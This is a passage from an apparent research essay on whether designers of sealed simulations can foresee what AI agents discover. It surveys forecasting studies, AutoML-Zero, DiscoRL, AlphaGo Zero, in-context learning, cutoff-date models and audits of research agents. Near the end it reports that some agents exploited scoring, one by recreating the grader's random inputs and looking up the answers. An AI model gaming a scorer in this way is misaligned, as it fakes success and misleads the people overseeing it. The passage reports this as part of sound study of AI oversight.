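The competition only allowed competitors to predict new links between concepts already in the network. A network from 2014 had no node for the transformer architecture, which researchers introduced in 2017, so no competitor could have predicted it by name. At best, a competitor could have predicted that researchers would combine some of its ingredients. Agents that start without human methods might not divide the subject into the same concepts as humans do, and the designers would then have no network to forecast from.

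### Which ideas will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether people and language models can tell which ideas will succeed. They described two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training, and asked which would do better on more benchmarks, so random guessing would be right half the time. They took the ideas and results from conference papers, with 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing.

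Wen and colleagues built a system that combined a literature search tool with a version of GPT-4.1 they had trained further on past results. It chose correctly in 77% of the test pairs. Without that training, GPT-4.1 chose correctly in about 52%, and other leading models of the time did about as well or slightly better. Wen and colleagues describe these scores as no better than guessing.

That description is a little harsh, because the researchers asked the models about each pair twice, reversing the order of the ideas, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored only 25%.

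The human experts did worse than the trained system. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that deals with human language, and assigned five to each of five topics. On a difficult set of 45 pairs, the panels' majority votes were right on 22 (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The experts' score rises to 60% if only the best performer on each topic is counted, but the team picked those performers after seeing the results.

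Individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, so the figure is only weak evidence that the experts shared a sense of what works.

Forty-five pairs is a small sample, and someone tossing a coin would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time. The experts also spent only nine minutes on each pair on average, and they might do better with more time or on other pairs. Still, they were specialists with complete descriptions of both ideas, and they couldn't tell which was better. Designers would be unwise to rely on their own intuition about techniques from a less familiar world.

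To guard against leaked answers, Wen and colleagues made sure each test pair had at least one idea from after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends, and limited the search tool to papers from before that date. They also told the language models that summarised the ideas to leave out the results.

The test best protected against leaked answers used ideas that nobody had put online. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea for another study, and language models had proposed half of them. The system was right about 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this test provides the weakest evidence of skill.

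A forecaster might also succeed by noticing superficial features. To check for this, Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, and the system's accuracy held up. They also had a language model suggest features that the system might prefer, such as mathematical complexity, and kept 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when the winning idea had more of a feature than the losing idea, and 68.5% when it had less. The system seems to rely somewhat on such features, but it still did much better than chance when they favored the losing idea.

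Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, but that version scored only 48%. The successful version was trained on outcomes alone and outputs no reasoning. A designer could use its answer to forecast which technique has the larger effect, but would not learn why the technique works or what else it might do.

The forecasts also seem to depend on knowledge of recent research. The same training raised GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model whose knowledge ended in 2021, from 45% to only 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that both its weaker reasoning and its outdated knowledge held it back. If agents in a sealed simulation develop a research tradition of their own, a forecaster will have no surrounding literature to learn from.

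In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained smaller models on comparisons from public leaderboards. These models matched or beat frontier models at forecasting which research ideas would succeed. However, the data came only from NLP, and they didn't measure how much the forecasts would help someone looking for new ideas.

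### How large the gain will be

Knowing which of two ideas is better doesn't tell designers how much more capable an agent will become. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked for numerical predictions. They chose eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a task, such as identifying dog breeds or estimating taxi fares. For each task, they started with a mediocre solution. A language model proposed four changes to it, then two further changes to each result, making 12 ideas. Three models did this for all eight tasks, producing 288 ideas, of which 269 gave usable results.

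Five leading models then predicted the new score from the current code, its score and the proposed change. To compare tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task. They measured skill mainly by R², which is 1 if predictions and outcomes fall on a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. The slope of the line is how much the prediction rises when the actual change rises by one unit.

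| Model | R² | Slope | Predicted the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

The outcomes explain about half the variation in the best model's predictions. Bansal and colleagues calculate that, under simple assumptions, the model's top-ranked idea would deliver on average about 70% of the gain from the best idea available. Some of the remaining error may come from noise in the results, because the researchers ran each idea only once.

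The figures for direction are less impressive than they look. Bansal and colleagues had asked for half the ideas to improve the score and half to worsen it, while still sounding like sincere proposals. The ideas often had the intended effect, so a judge who could detect only the intention behind each one would have predicted the direction correctly roughly three quarters of the time.

All the slopes are below 1, which means that when changes were large, the models predicted smaller ones. For an actual improvement of 2σ, the best model predicted about 1.2σ. Bansal and colleagues call this systematic underestimation, but even a good forecaster would underestimate large changes to some extent when uncertain. A forecaster who can't tell which of ten promising ideas will be outstanding should predict a moderate gain for each, and the outstanding one will then beat its forecast. A perfectly calibrated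 forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49, which is lower than Opus 5.5's.

Calibrated forecasts offer designers little reassurance, because designers care most about exceptional cases. A forecast can be right on average and still greatly underestimate the one technique that makes an agent dangerous.

Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's forecasts had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 for classifying dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold stronger penalty on large weights in the initial classifier, intending to make the score worse. Opus 5.5 predicted a fall of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1σ. Forecasters who do well on one type of problem may do badly on another, and a simulated world could present many unfamiliar types.

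Leaked answers are a greater worry here than in Wen and colleagues' study. The competitions are old and have public leaderboards, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of successful solutions. Bansal and colleagues barred the models that implemented the ideas from searching for solutions online, but they didn't test what the forecasting models had memorized. The tasks were also small, with a limit of 15 minutes per run, so the results are weak evidence about predicting the effect of a new way to train a large language model.

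Designers might improve on these forecasts by studying the agents' earlier experiments. Bansal and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wang and colleagues, in which records of past experiments improved language models' predictions. Such records would help most with techniques similar to those the agents have already tried.

### Judging an idea and thinking of one

In the experiments that tested forecasts of which ideas would work and how large the gains would be, the forecaster received each idea and only had to judge it. Opus 5.5 usually saw the exact code. The designers of a simulation would first have to think of the technique, and a system that judges techniques well may be no help with one that nobody has thought of.

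They could ask language models to write the list. Bansal and colleagues asked models to propose their own improvements, and 88% of Fable 5.1's proposals raised the score. But the starting solutions were deliberately mediocre, and many proposals applied familiar methods, such as adding the distance to the nearest airports when predicting taxi fares. Raising a mediocre score with known methods is much easier than inventing a technique that experts don't have.

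A judge could still help by shortening a long list. Suppose a program writes 10,000 new update rules, of which 10 work, and a judge classifies each rule correctly 82% of the time. The judge would keep about 8 of the good rules, along with about 1,800 bad ones. This would spare the designers most of the experiments, but they would still need to run about 1,800 to find the 8 rules that work. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the judge is as accurate on strange rules as on familiar ones.

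## Experiments that start without human methods

Some researchers have built programs that write learning algorithms at random, test them and keep the ones that work. These experiments are the closest tests of what designers can foresee, because the programs start without the techniques they might find. But the researchers always supplied something at the start, and that explains much of what the programs found.

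### AutoML-Zero

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved complete machine learning algorithms from simple mathematical operations. Each algorithm is a short program with three functions. Setup fills in the starting values, Predict produces an answer for an example, and Learn runs once the correct answer is available. The functions share a small memory for numbers, vectors and matrices. The researchers allowed 65 operations, all typically learned by high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. They left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

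The search begins with a population of empty programs. In each cycle, it picks ten programs at random, copies the best one, usually changes the copy, adds it to the population, and deletes the oldest program. A change can insert or remove an instruction, replace a whole function with random instructions, or alter one detail, such as where an instruction writes its result. In the main experiments, 10,000 processes ran for five days, each testing thousands of programs per second.

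They needed this many because good programs are rare. On simple linear problems, only about one random program in ten million beat a hand-written method, even though the researchers allowed only the necessary operations. Evolution was five times more efficient than random search on these problems, and its advantage grew on harder ones, because it can build on partial successes.

To see whether the search could find a neural network, Real and colleagues took the correct answers from "teacher" networks with two layers and random weights. For an input x, a teacher with weights M and u gives

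L(x) = u · max(0, Mx).

When the search used only one teacher, the resulting program had the teacher's formula and weights written into its code, so it had nothing to learn. With many teachers, such as 100, no fixed set of weights would work, and the search produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation.

The evolved version differs slightly from textbook backpropagation. To adjust a weight in the second layer, the textbook method multiplies the error by the output of the unit feeding that weight. The evolved code multiplies the error by 1 if the unit is active and by 0 if it isn't. Someone who had forecast backpropagation would have predicted the kind of technique but not the exact method.

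This forecast would have been easy, because the researchers had restricted the search to operations used in two-layer networks and fixed the length of each function to match the known solution. They loosened these restrictions in the next experiment but again began the search with empty programs. The programs had to tell apart pairs of image classes. In 13 of 20 runs, the best program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on unseen pairs. The best program overall scored 84.1% on a final test, compared with 82.2% for the hand-designed network and 77.7% for a simpler linear method.

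That program added noise to its inputs, multiplied inputs together, scaled each gradient to the same length, and made predictions using the sum of all the weights it had held during training. People already used versions of all four tricks, so these were rediscoveries.

Designers could also have predicted that some techniques would not appear. The programs handled one example at a time, so they could not express batch normalisation, which adjusts values across several examples. This forecast is more reliable than most because it follows from the search's programming language. Such forecasts are much less useful if agents have a general-purpose language, which excludes hardly any techniques.

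Real and colleagues then tested whether the conditions of a task determine which tricks evolve. They started each population with the working two-layer network and ran every experiment 30 times.

| Condition | What evolved | Runs under this condition | Control runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples instead of 800 | Noise added inside the network | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 10 passes through the data instead of 100 | A learning rate that falls during training | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
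| Ten classes of image | A learning rate calculated from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

A machine learning researcher could have predicted the noise and the falling learning rate. Noise makes it harder for a network to memorise a few examples, and a falling learning rate lets it take large steps at first and small ones later. But the noise appeared in only 8 of 30 runs. At that rate, designers who ran one test would have a 73% chance of missing it, and they would need ten runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

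Nobody has explained why evolution preferred the learning rate in the ten-class runs, and Real and colleagues write that they don't know. After 30 runs, designers could confidently predict that it would turn up in most of the next 30, but theory would not have led them to expect it before the first run.

Explaining the evolved programs took a lot of work. The researchers automatically removed the many redundant instructions from the raw code, then looked for snippets that had appeared in independent runs. To check whether a snippet mattered, they deleted it to see if performance fell, or inserted it into a simpler program to see if performance rose. Some lines worked by coincidence. For example, a program might set its learning rate to a product of two vectors because the product happened to be a good value on the training tasks. It might not be a good value on new tasks, so the researchers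 had to find such lines and replace them by hand. Designers who find a technique in a simulation would have to check for similar coincidences before assuming that its benefit carries over to our world.

### DiscoRL

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Human-designed learning rules often have the agent predict its future reward, using a value function, and correct each prediction using its own later predictions, which is called bootstrapping. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) presents a system that learned both what to predict and how to learn from the predictions. It found its own alternative to value functions and its own bootstrapping mechanism. Although the system had trained only on toy environments, the resulting rule worked reasonably well on Atari video games.

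*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor, DiscoRL, as a rule that outperforms many existing ones. The rule is a neural network called the meta-network. It takes an agent's predictions and rewards and produces a loss, the quantity the agent should reduce. Some of the agent's predictions have no assigned meaning, so the meta-network can determine what they come to represent. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first update rule is random too.

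In simplified form, an agent with weights θ takes the step

θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ, η),

where η stands for the weights of the meta-network, L is the loss it produces, and α is the size of the step. If J(θ′) is the reward that the updated agent earns, the system improves the rule by following the slope

dJ/dη = dJ/dθ′ · dθ′/dη.

The chain rule, as in backpropagation, relates a change in the learning rule to an agent's reward by multiplying two factors. One measures how a change to the agent would affect its reward, and the other measures how a change to the learning rule would have affected the agent. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, provides these slopes, and the learning rule they share gradually becomes faster and stronger.

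DiscoRL starts with neural networks, gradient descent and backpropagation, but without a human update rule for reinforcement learning. A process outside the agents discovers the rule by comparing how well they do and changing the rule they all use. A villager in a simbox has no access to such a process, but designers who automatically adjust an agent architecture from one simulation to the next would be running one.

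Oh and colleagues report in *Nature* that Disco57, a version that learned from 57 Atari games, scored 13.86 on those games. The score is an average over the middle half of the games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. Disco57 beat all earlier rules, including MuZero, DeepMind's strongest human-designed system for these games. The comparison somewhat favours Disco57 because it learned from the same games. The DeepMind team reports that its rules also do well in environments that played no part in the discovery, which is a fairer test.

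A later version, Disco103, learned from more varied environments. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that it matched or surpassed human-designed objectives on Atari and two other benchmarks, but notes that learning alongside a teammate is a different problem. Whenever one agent changes, the other's environment changes too, and it adapts in response. A learning rule that works for single agents might therefore do worse in the small societies that Cannell wants to simulate.

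Disco57 reached its best rule after about 600 million steps in each game, or 34.2 billion in total, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), which describes a smaller version of the same procedure. *GREMLIN* used about 225 million steps, roughly 150 times fewer. The DeepMind team found that the rule improved as the number and variety of environments increased, so if a small simulation produces no good techniques, a larger one still might.

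Even people who have a copy of the rule find it hard to predict how well it will perform on a new task. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested Disco103 on small games against DQN, a well-known human-designed method. Disco103 scored higher than DQN in a game of catching a ball that never stops bouncing (0.94 to 0.77, where 1 is close to perfect) but lower in a tracking task (0.73 to 0.96).

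Oh and colleagues could partly explain what they had found. The predictions without assigned meanings tracked large rewards in the near future and how varied the agent's future choices would be, although nobody had told the system to predict either. However, this analysis covered Disco57 and did not explain what Disco103 does with its memory, a set of numbers it carries from one update to the next.

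Luo investigated this by resetting the memory to zero after every update. He also multiplied all the rewards in a simple game by constants between 0.001 and 1,000, which changes their size but not which strategy is best. Disco103 learned well over the whole range with its memory intact, but only for constants of 1 or more when the memory was reset. The memory seems to help the rule cope with very small rewards. PopArt, a technique people developed for rescaling rewards, helped mainly with large rewards in Luo's tests. A forecaster who expected the system to develop some way of handling the size of rewards would have been right, but PopArt would have been a poor guess at the method.

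Another of Luo's tests shows how such explanations can be wrong. When he reversed the game's controls partway through, Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN. But DQN was still learning from a large store of experience collected before the reversal. Once Luo made the two systems' stores the same size, DQN did slightly better. Without that check, he might have credited the discovered rule with an adaptability it did not have.

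### How AlphaGo Zero treated human openings

Another kind of experiment gives a system its learning algorithm but withholds human knowledge of the task. One example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind. Its discoveries are about Go rather than machine learning techniques, but people have studied Go for thousands of years, so they can compare those discoveries with an unusually complete record of human ones.

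*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a program that started from completely random play and learned only from games against itself. Its only input was the black and white stones on the board. A neural network suggested moves and predicted the winner, a search algorithm used the network to choose better moves, and the network learned from the resulting games. After three days, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it had surpassed the strongest earlier version.

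Go players learn standard sequences of moves for the corners of the board, called joseki. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero project, said in an interview that during training the program found all the joseki that humans played, then began to drop some of them in favour of sequences that people didn't know. Top players now study those sequences. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the interview.

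Anyone who stopped the experiment early would have concluded that the program was converging on human practice. So if a system rediscovers what people know, that is weak evidence that it will stop there.

AlphaGo Zero also made its discoveries in a different order from humans. Beginners learn early about ladders, which are chains of captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024). Designers who assume that agents rediscover techniques in the human order might wrongly conclude that an agent without some elementary technique can't have any advanced ones.

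Results in chess are similar. AlphaZero, a more general version of the program, started with only the rules and independently found each of the 12 most popular human openings, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. The researchers saved copies of the network during training and tested whether a simple formula could read a concept, such as a threat of checkmate, from the network's internal activity. A formula scored 0 if it did no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it was perfectly accurate. One concept was how Stockfish, a chess program with a hand-written evaluation, rated a position overall. From 64,000 training steps onwards, formulas for this rating scored above 0.75. Many other concepts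 started to become readable at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results.

This method can find only concepts that people already have, but the formulas' errors were also informative. The researchers looked at the positions where the formula for Stockfish's evaluation was most wrong. In all 12 cases where the formula was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can leave this out because its search follows exchanges to the end, whereas AlphaZero's network often has to account for upcoming moves itself. Designers could look for unfamiliar techniques inside an agent in the same way, by checking where their best description of it fails and what those cases have in common.

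Go and chess favour rediscovery, because the program faces exactly the same game as human players. A simulated world might pose different learning problems.

People can miss a good idea for reasons that have little to do with its difficulty. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, players moved through a network of points that gave rewards or losses. The best strategy was to accept several early losses to reach the largest rewards. Only one of 600 human participants discovered it, because people took paths with early losses less often than they would have by choosing at random. A standard learning agent that practised on 1,000 such networks found it in under five minutes.

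People could learn the strategy once they had seen it. In 9 of 15 groups that included machines, human players picked it up in every generation, even after the machines had left. Designers therefore have some hope of understanding an agent's discovery without having foreseen it. They might also improve their forecasts by asking which kinds of ideas people systematically avoid.

### Whether independent runs agree

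AutoML-Zero repeated its experiment 30 times, which is unusual. DiscoRL and AlphaGo Zero were expensive to run, so the published accounts mostly describe one or two runs. Designers need to know how much results vary between runs to predict an agent's discoveries from a test run.

Biologists similarly ask whether evolution would produce the same animals if it started over. Wagenaar and Adami (2004), in *Influence of Chance, History, and Adaptation on Digital Evolution*, studied this question with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time. They evolved several populations in one environment, then moved copies of them to a new one. The environments rewarded the organisms for performing certain logical computations.

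The copies generally adapted quickly, but a population's history still affected how well it did. History mattered less when the two environments were very different, because adaptation then outweighed the earlier differences. Populations that had developed few computations in their first environment could not acquire them in the second. If agents in a sealed simulation need one technique to find another, chance differences early in a run could determine whether the second technique ever appears.

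*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied convergence in programs written by a language model. The programs compete in Core War, a game in which each tries to take over a shared memory and crash its opponents. In every round, the language model modifies programs until it has one that beats all the winners of previous rounds. Over many rounds, programs from independent runs became more alike in behavior, but their source code did not converge in the same way.

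This is encouraging for forecasts of effect, and to some extent for forecasts of kind. If several runs end with programs that behave alike, designers can reasonably expect another run to produce a similar program. But its code may differ, so a filter that searches for the exact code from an earlier run would probably miss it. Designers who want to detect a technique should test how programs behave.

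The runs may also agree partly because the same language model wrote every program. The model was presumably trained on text about Core War, and its tendencies could push separate runs in the same direction. Runs by research agents that share a language model are less independent than they look for the same reason. Digital organisms have no such shared knowledge, although they share an instruction set and a designer.

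Convergence in thirty runs is also weak evidence about rare discoveries. If each run has a 1% chance of producing some technique, the chance that none of the 30 produces it is 74%. Designers who run a simulation a few dozen times can learn which techniques agents usually discover, but they should not assume they have seen every technique agents could discover.

### Techniques that form inside a network

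The clearest evidence that networks develop their own learning procedures comes from systems whose weights no longer change. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to train a network on a series of related tasks. The network had a memory that carried information from one moment to the next. After training, the researchers froze its weights and gave it new tasks. It kept improving within each one using only its memory, so the original algorithm had produced a second learning algorithm inside the network.

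The same thing happens in language models. A model given a few examples of a task in its prompt can often do the task on a new case, even though its weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning and have tried to identify the algorithm behind it, mostly in small transformers trained on simple problems.

Suppose that a prompt contains N pairs of inputs and outputs, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), and that every output follows the rule y = w · x for some unknown w. One way to find w is to start from zero and take a step of gradient descent on half the average squared error. This gives

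w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

so the prediction for a new input x is

(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).

A simplified version of a transformer's attention mechanism, which leaves out one step of the usual calculation, can compute the same thing. It compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up values from the earlier examples, weighting each value by how well its input matches the new one. If xᵢ · x measures the match and yᵢ is the value, the sum is the same as the one above, up to a constant factor.

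Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) pointed out this correspondence in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, then trained small transformers of this type on a stream of regression problems. The trained networks made almost the same predictions as gradient descent. They learned to do this in training, as the researchers had supplied only the attention layers and the problems.

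Other researchers dispute how far the finding goes. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found that some transformers resembled gradient descent while others came closer to solving the problem exactly, depending on the network's depth and the noise in the data. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning* that the layers of a trained transformer improve its answer much faster than gradient descent would. They found a better match with Newton's method, which also uses information about how the slope changes.

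It is hard to tell which algorithm a network has learned, partly because good algorithms tend to give the same answers. On an easy regression problem, gradient descent and Newton's method both end up near the correct weights, so the network's final predictions can't show which one it uses. Researchers have to look at its intermediate layers or choose problems on which the methods give different answers.

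It is even less clear what large language models do when they learn in context. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, noted that much of the earlier evidence came from networks trained specifically for in-context learning on artificial problems. They compared in-context learning with gradient descent in a model trained on ordinary text and found that the two behaved differently. For instance, changing the order of the examples affected them differently. An ordinary step of gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order.

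All the proposed algorithms were already known, perhaps because networks tend to rediscover standard methods, or perhaps because researchers compare networks only with methods they have heard of. Designers of a simulation would face the same limitation with more complicated agents. They could reasonably predict that an agent who grows up among many varied tasks will develop some way of learning quickly from experience. But the research so far gives them much less basis for predicting which algorithm it will be, and not much more for recognising it afterwards.

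### Models without modern knowledge

Cannell's plan relies on controlling what agents know. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* argues that a general learning system depends on its objective, its architecture and, most importantly, the data environment it trains in. In the strongest version of this claim, the training data completely constrain what an agent can do, so an agent who has never encountered machine learning cannot do any.

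AlphaGo Zero shows why this, even if true in a sense, is little help in predicting what an agent will discover. All of its data came from the rules of Go and its own play, which determined what it could learn. But people had known those rules, which fit on a page, for thousands of years without working out the new joseki. Designers may know everything that went into an agent without knowing what follows from it. Cannell himself writes that great creative achievements depend on long chains of thought that search through possible designs, and such a search can lead far beyond the data it started from.

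Language models trained only on old text offer a more direct test. Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues (2025) built a set of these models called Ranke-4B, each with 4 billion parameters and trained on 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained separate versions on text from before 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. They built the models mainly to help historians, who could ask one what people thought at the time and get answers that weren't influenced by knowledge of later events.

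Such a model could also show what someone can derive from the knowledge of the period. If its training text stops at 1913, the text may cover special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, but not general relativity, which he completed in 1915. For machine learning, the text could include calculus and Cauchy's description of gradient descent, which together provide most of what backpropagation requires. If the model worked out how to train a layered network, that would be strong evidence against a strict version of Cannell's claim.

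Failure would prove much less, because it might only mean that the model is too small. Models with 4 billion parameters don't discover new physics even when they train on modern text. A useful experiment would need a second model of the same size trained on modern text, and problems that the second model could solve by reasoning instead of memory.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on English text from before 1931. They tested whether it could write programs in Python, a language created decades later. With a few examples in the prompt, it could sometimes write very simple programs, mostly by making small changes to those examples. In one case, it correctly reversed a cipher by changing an addition to a subtraction. It performed far worse than a similar model trained on modern text.

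This result is modest, but it counts against the idea that a system can do nothing its training data didn't cover. The model had read nothing about digital computers, yet a few examples were enough for it to make some use of a programming language. But the researchers supplied those examples, so the test shows how much a small leak of information can provide, not that the model would have thought of programming by itself.

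Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. Archives misdate some documents, and modern editions of old books add introductions and footnotes. Talkie's developers filtered their text for anachronisms, but their models still knew about some later events, such as Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. Even if only 0.01% of Ranke-4B's 80 billion tokens came from later text, the model would have read 8 million tokens of it, about as much as 80 books. Developers who want a model to hold a conversation may introduce more later knowledge by having a modern model write or grade the model's practice answers.

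An apparent rediscovery is therefore hard to interpret. If a model with a 1913 training cutoff described backpropagation, sceptics would first want to search its training text for pages from later textbooks. Designers who generate a simulated world from scratch would avoid misdated books, but they would still have to keep their own knowledge of computing out of its stories, tools and characters.

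Filtering by subject is an alternative to filtering by date. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did poorly on questions about that subject but about as well as unfiltered models on others. They also resisted relearning the missing material through 300 million tokens of further training on it. But they could use the relevant information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

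The filter removed the models' knowledge of the subject but not their ability to reason about it. An agent in a sealed simulation could likewise lack knowledge of machine learning but still be able to reason about it. It might show no knowledge of optimizers throughout the test, then make good use of the first textbook it reads after graduating.

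## Audits of what language-model research agents find

Unlike the villagers in a simbox, a research agent has a language model trained on much of the machine learning literature and a computer on which to try out ideas. The people overseeing it can read the same literature, so they should find its discoveries easier to foresee than the designers of a simbox would find the villagers' discoveries. In 2026, several teams examined what such agents came up with. Most of it was what a specialist might have suggested, though some newer models look less predictable.

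This finding is only partly encouraging for sealed simulations. If the agents are predictable because they draw on papers their overseers have also read, the finding doesn't apply to a world where nobody has read those papers.

### The loop of proposal and test

A research agent works in a sandbox, a restricted part of a computer where it can write and run programs without affecting anything outside. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. The agent receives a description of the problem, limits on time and cost, and sometimes starting code. One session of the language model reads related papers and the best earlier solutions, then writes several ideas. Separate sessions turn the ideas into programs. A program that the agents can use but not read or change scores each attempt, and the sessions revise their programs in response. The system then ranks all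 the attempts and starts a new round.

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, put the loop into symbols. If C_{t−1} is the code before step t, and m_t is the change the agent makes, the new code is

C_t = C_{t−1} ⊕ m_t,

where ⊕ means applying the change. The performance of a run with T steps is that of its best version. If higher scores are better, this is

P = max perf(C_t), for t from 1 to T.

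When an agent keeps its best-scoring version, that version may also have won partly by luck. Suppose an agent tries 150 equally good methods, and each score contains random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best score will be about 2.6 points too high on average. A rising score is therefore weak evidence of a discovery until someone tests the winning method on fresh data.

### Seven models on 36 tasks

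*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked at what the winning programs contained. The study tested seven models that were recent in June 2026: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro and LongCat 2.0. Of the 36 tasks, 15 involved making computing systems faster, 10 were puzzles, 7 involved developing models, and 4 required low-level code for graphics processors.

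Each task came with working but deliberately poor code, and an expert had written a better solution for comparison. The agents had 2 to 12 hours to improve the code. Every model attempted every task three times, for a total of 756 runs. The study, including further experiments on how agents use past experience, cost roughly $100,000 in model fees.

For each task, the team kept the best of each model's three solutions, which left 252. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the starting code with the final code, read the agent's records, and assigned each solution to one of eight categories. A solution counted as novel only if a competent practitioner would not recognise its core idea as a known technique. People then reviewed every solution that Claude Opus 4.8 had classified as novel.

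The largest category, with 111 solutions (44%), combined several known techniques. In one, an agent had to speed up a text search engine. It began with the textbook method, an index listing which documents contain each word, then added about a dozen standard optimisations over more than 20 rounds. Another 122 solutions fell into five other categories, including adjusting settings and swapping in a single textbook algorithm.

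Sixteen solutions (6%) exploited the scoring, and GPT-5.5 produced half of them. In one task, agents had to calculate how many edits separate the two strings in each of a million pairs. One agent worked out how the scoring program generated its random strings, recreated all the pairs during the warm-up, and looked up the answers when the timing started.

Only three solutions (1.2%) remained in the novel category after the human review:

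- GLM-5.2 designed a circuit that compares numbers without ancillas, which are spare bits for holding intermediate results. It combined Fredkin gates, which swap two bits when a third bit is 1, with algebraic normal form, a way of writing logical functions using only AND and exclusive-or.
- Kimi K2.7 Code had to predict the next frame of a video. It based its prediction on optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture is moving, and used this to shift the image into place.
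- LongCat 2.0 had to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits in its weights as possible. The usual method uses gradients to rank the bits. LongCat instead identified a few bits in the network's batch normalisation layers that acted as a chokepoint for the whole network.

Li and colleagues point out that all three used familiar components in unexpected ways. A forecaster could have named optical flow as a likely component of a video predictor, much as entrants in Science4Cast predicted which known concepts researchers would combine. But most of the work would have remained after naming the components, especially for the circuit.

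An example in the instructions to Opus 4.8 may have influenced how it classified LongCat's solution. The example illustrated a novel approach by turning a bit-flip attack into an analysis of which weight would make the network collapse if set to zero, and LongCat's solution closely resembles it. Human reviewers did confirm the classification.

### What the count leaves out

The count of three is deliberately conservative. Opus 4.8 had instructions to choose a conventional category when unsure, and people checked only the solutions it had called novel, so they did not review any new idea it mislabeled as a combination of known techniques. The team also excluded the 504 solutions that did not score best in their group of three, although an original idea may well score badly at first.

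The tasks also favoured known techniques. An agent can do well without inventing anything if the starting code is deliberately poor and an expert has already written a better version. A system already close to the limit of known methods would be a better place to look for new techniques.

Recognising a technique is also easier than predicting it. An expert may recognise all 12 optimisations in a stack without having been able to predict which 12 the agent would choose. Designers can therefore conclude from the count that most of the techniques would have been familiar to them, but not that they would have foreseen each solution.

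When Li and colleagues averaged the three runs, the gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap fell to 0.122 when they counted only the best run, so weaker models could sometimes get close to the strongest ones. Designers who ran a weaker model once might badly underestimate what it could do on another attempt.

### Are newer models less predictable?

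The seven models predate GPT-6 Astra and the other leading systems of autumn 2026. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) tested six newer models, including Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. He gave them seven language-processing papers that had appeared in the previous ten weeks, so little follow-up work existed for them to copy. Working alone or as a team, each model proposed five small experiments per paper, for a total of 415 proposals.

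The study also tested how predictable the proposals were. Given only a paper and no literature search, each of the six models listed ten follow-up experiments it would propose. Only 44% of the 415 proposals matched something on these lists, even though the same models wrote both the guesses and the proposals, and each paper had 60 guesses for about 60 proposals.

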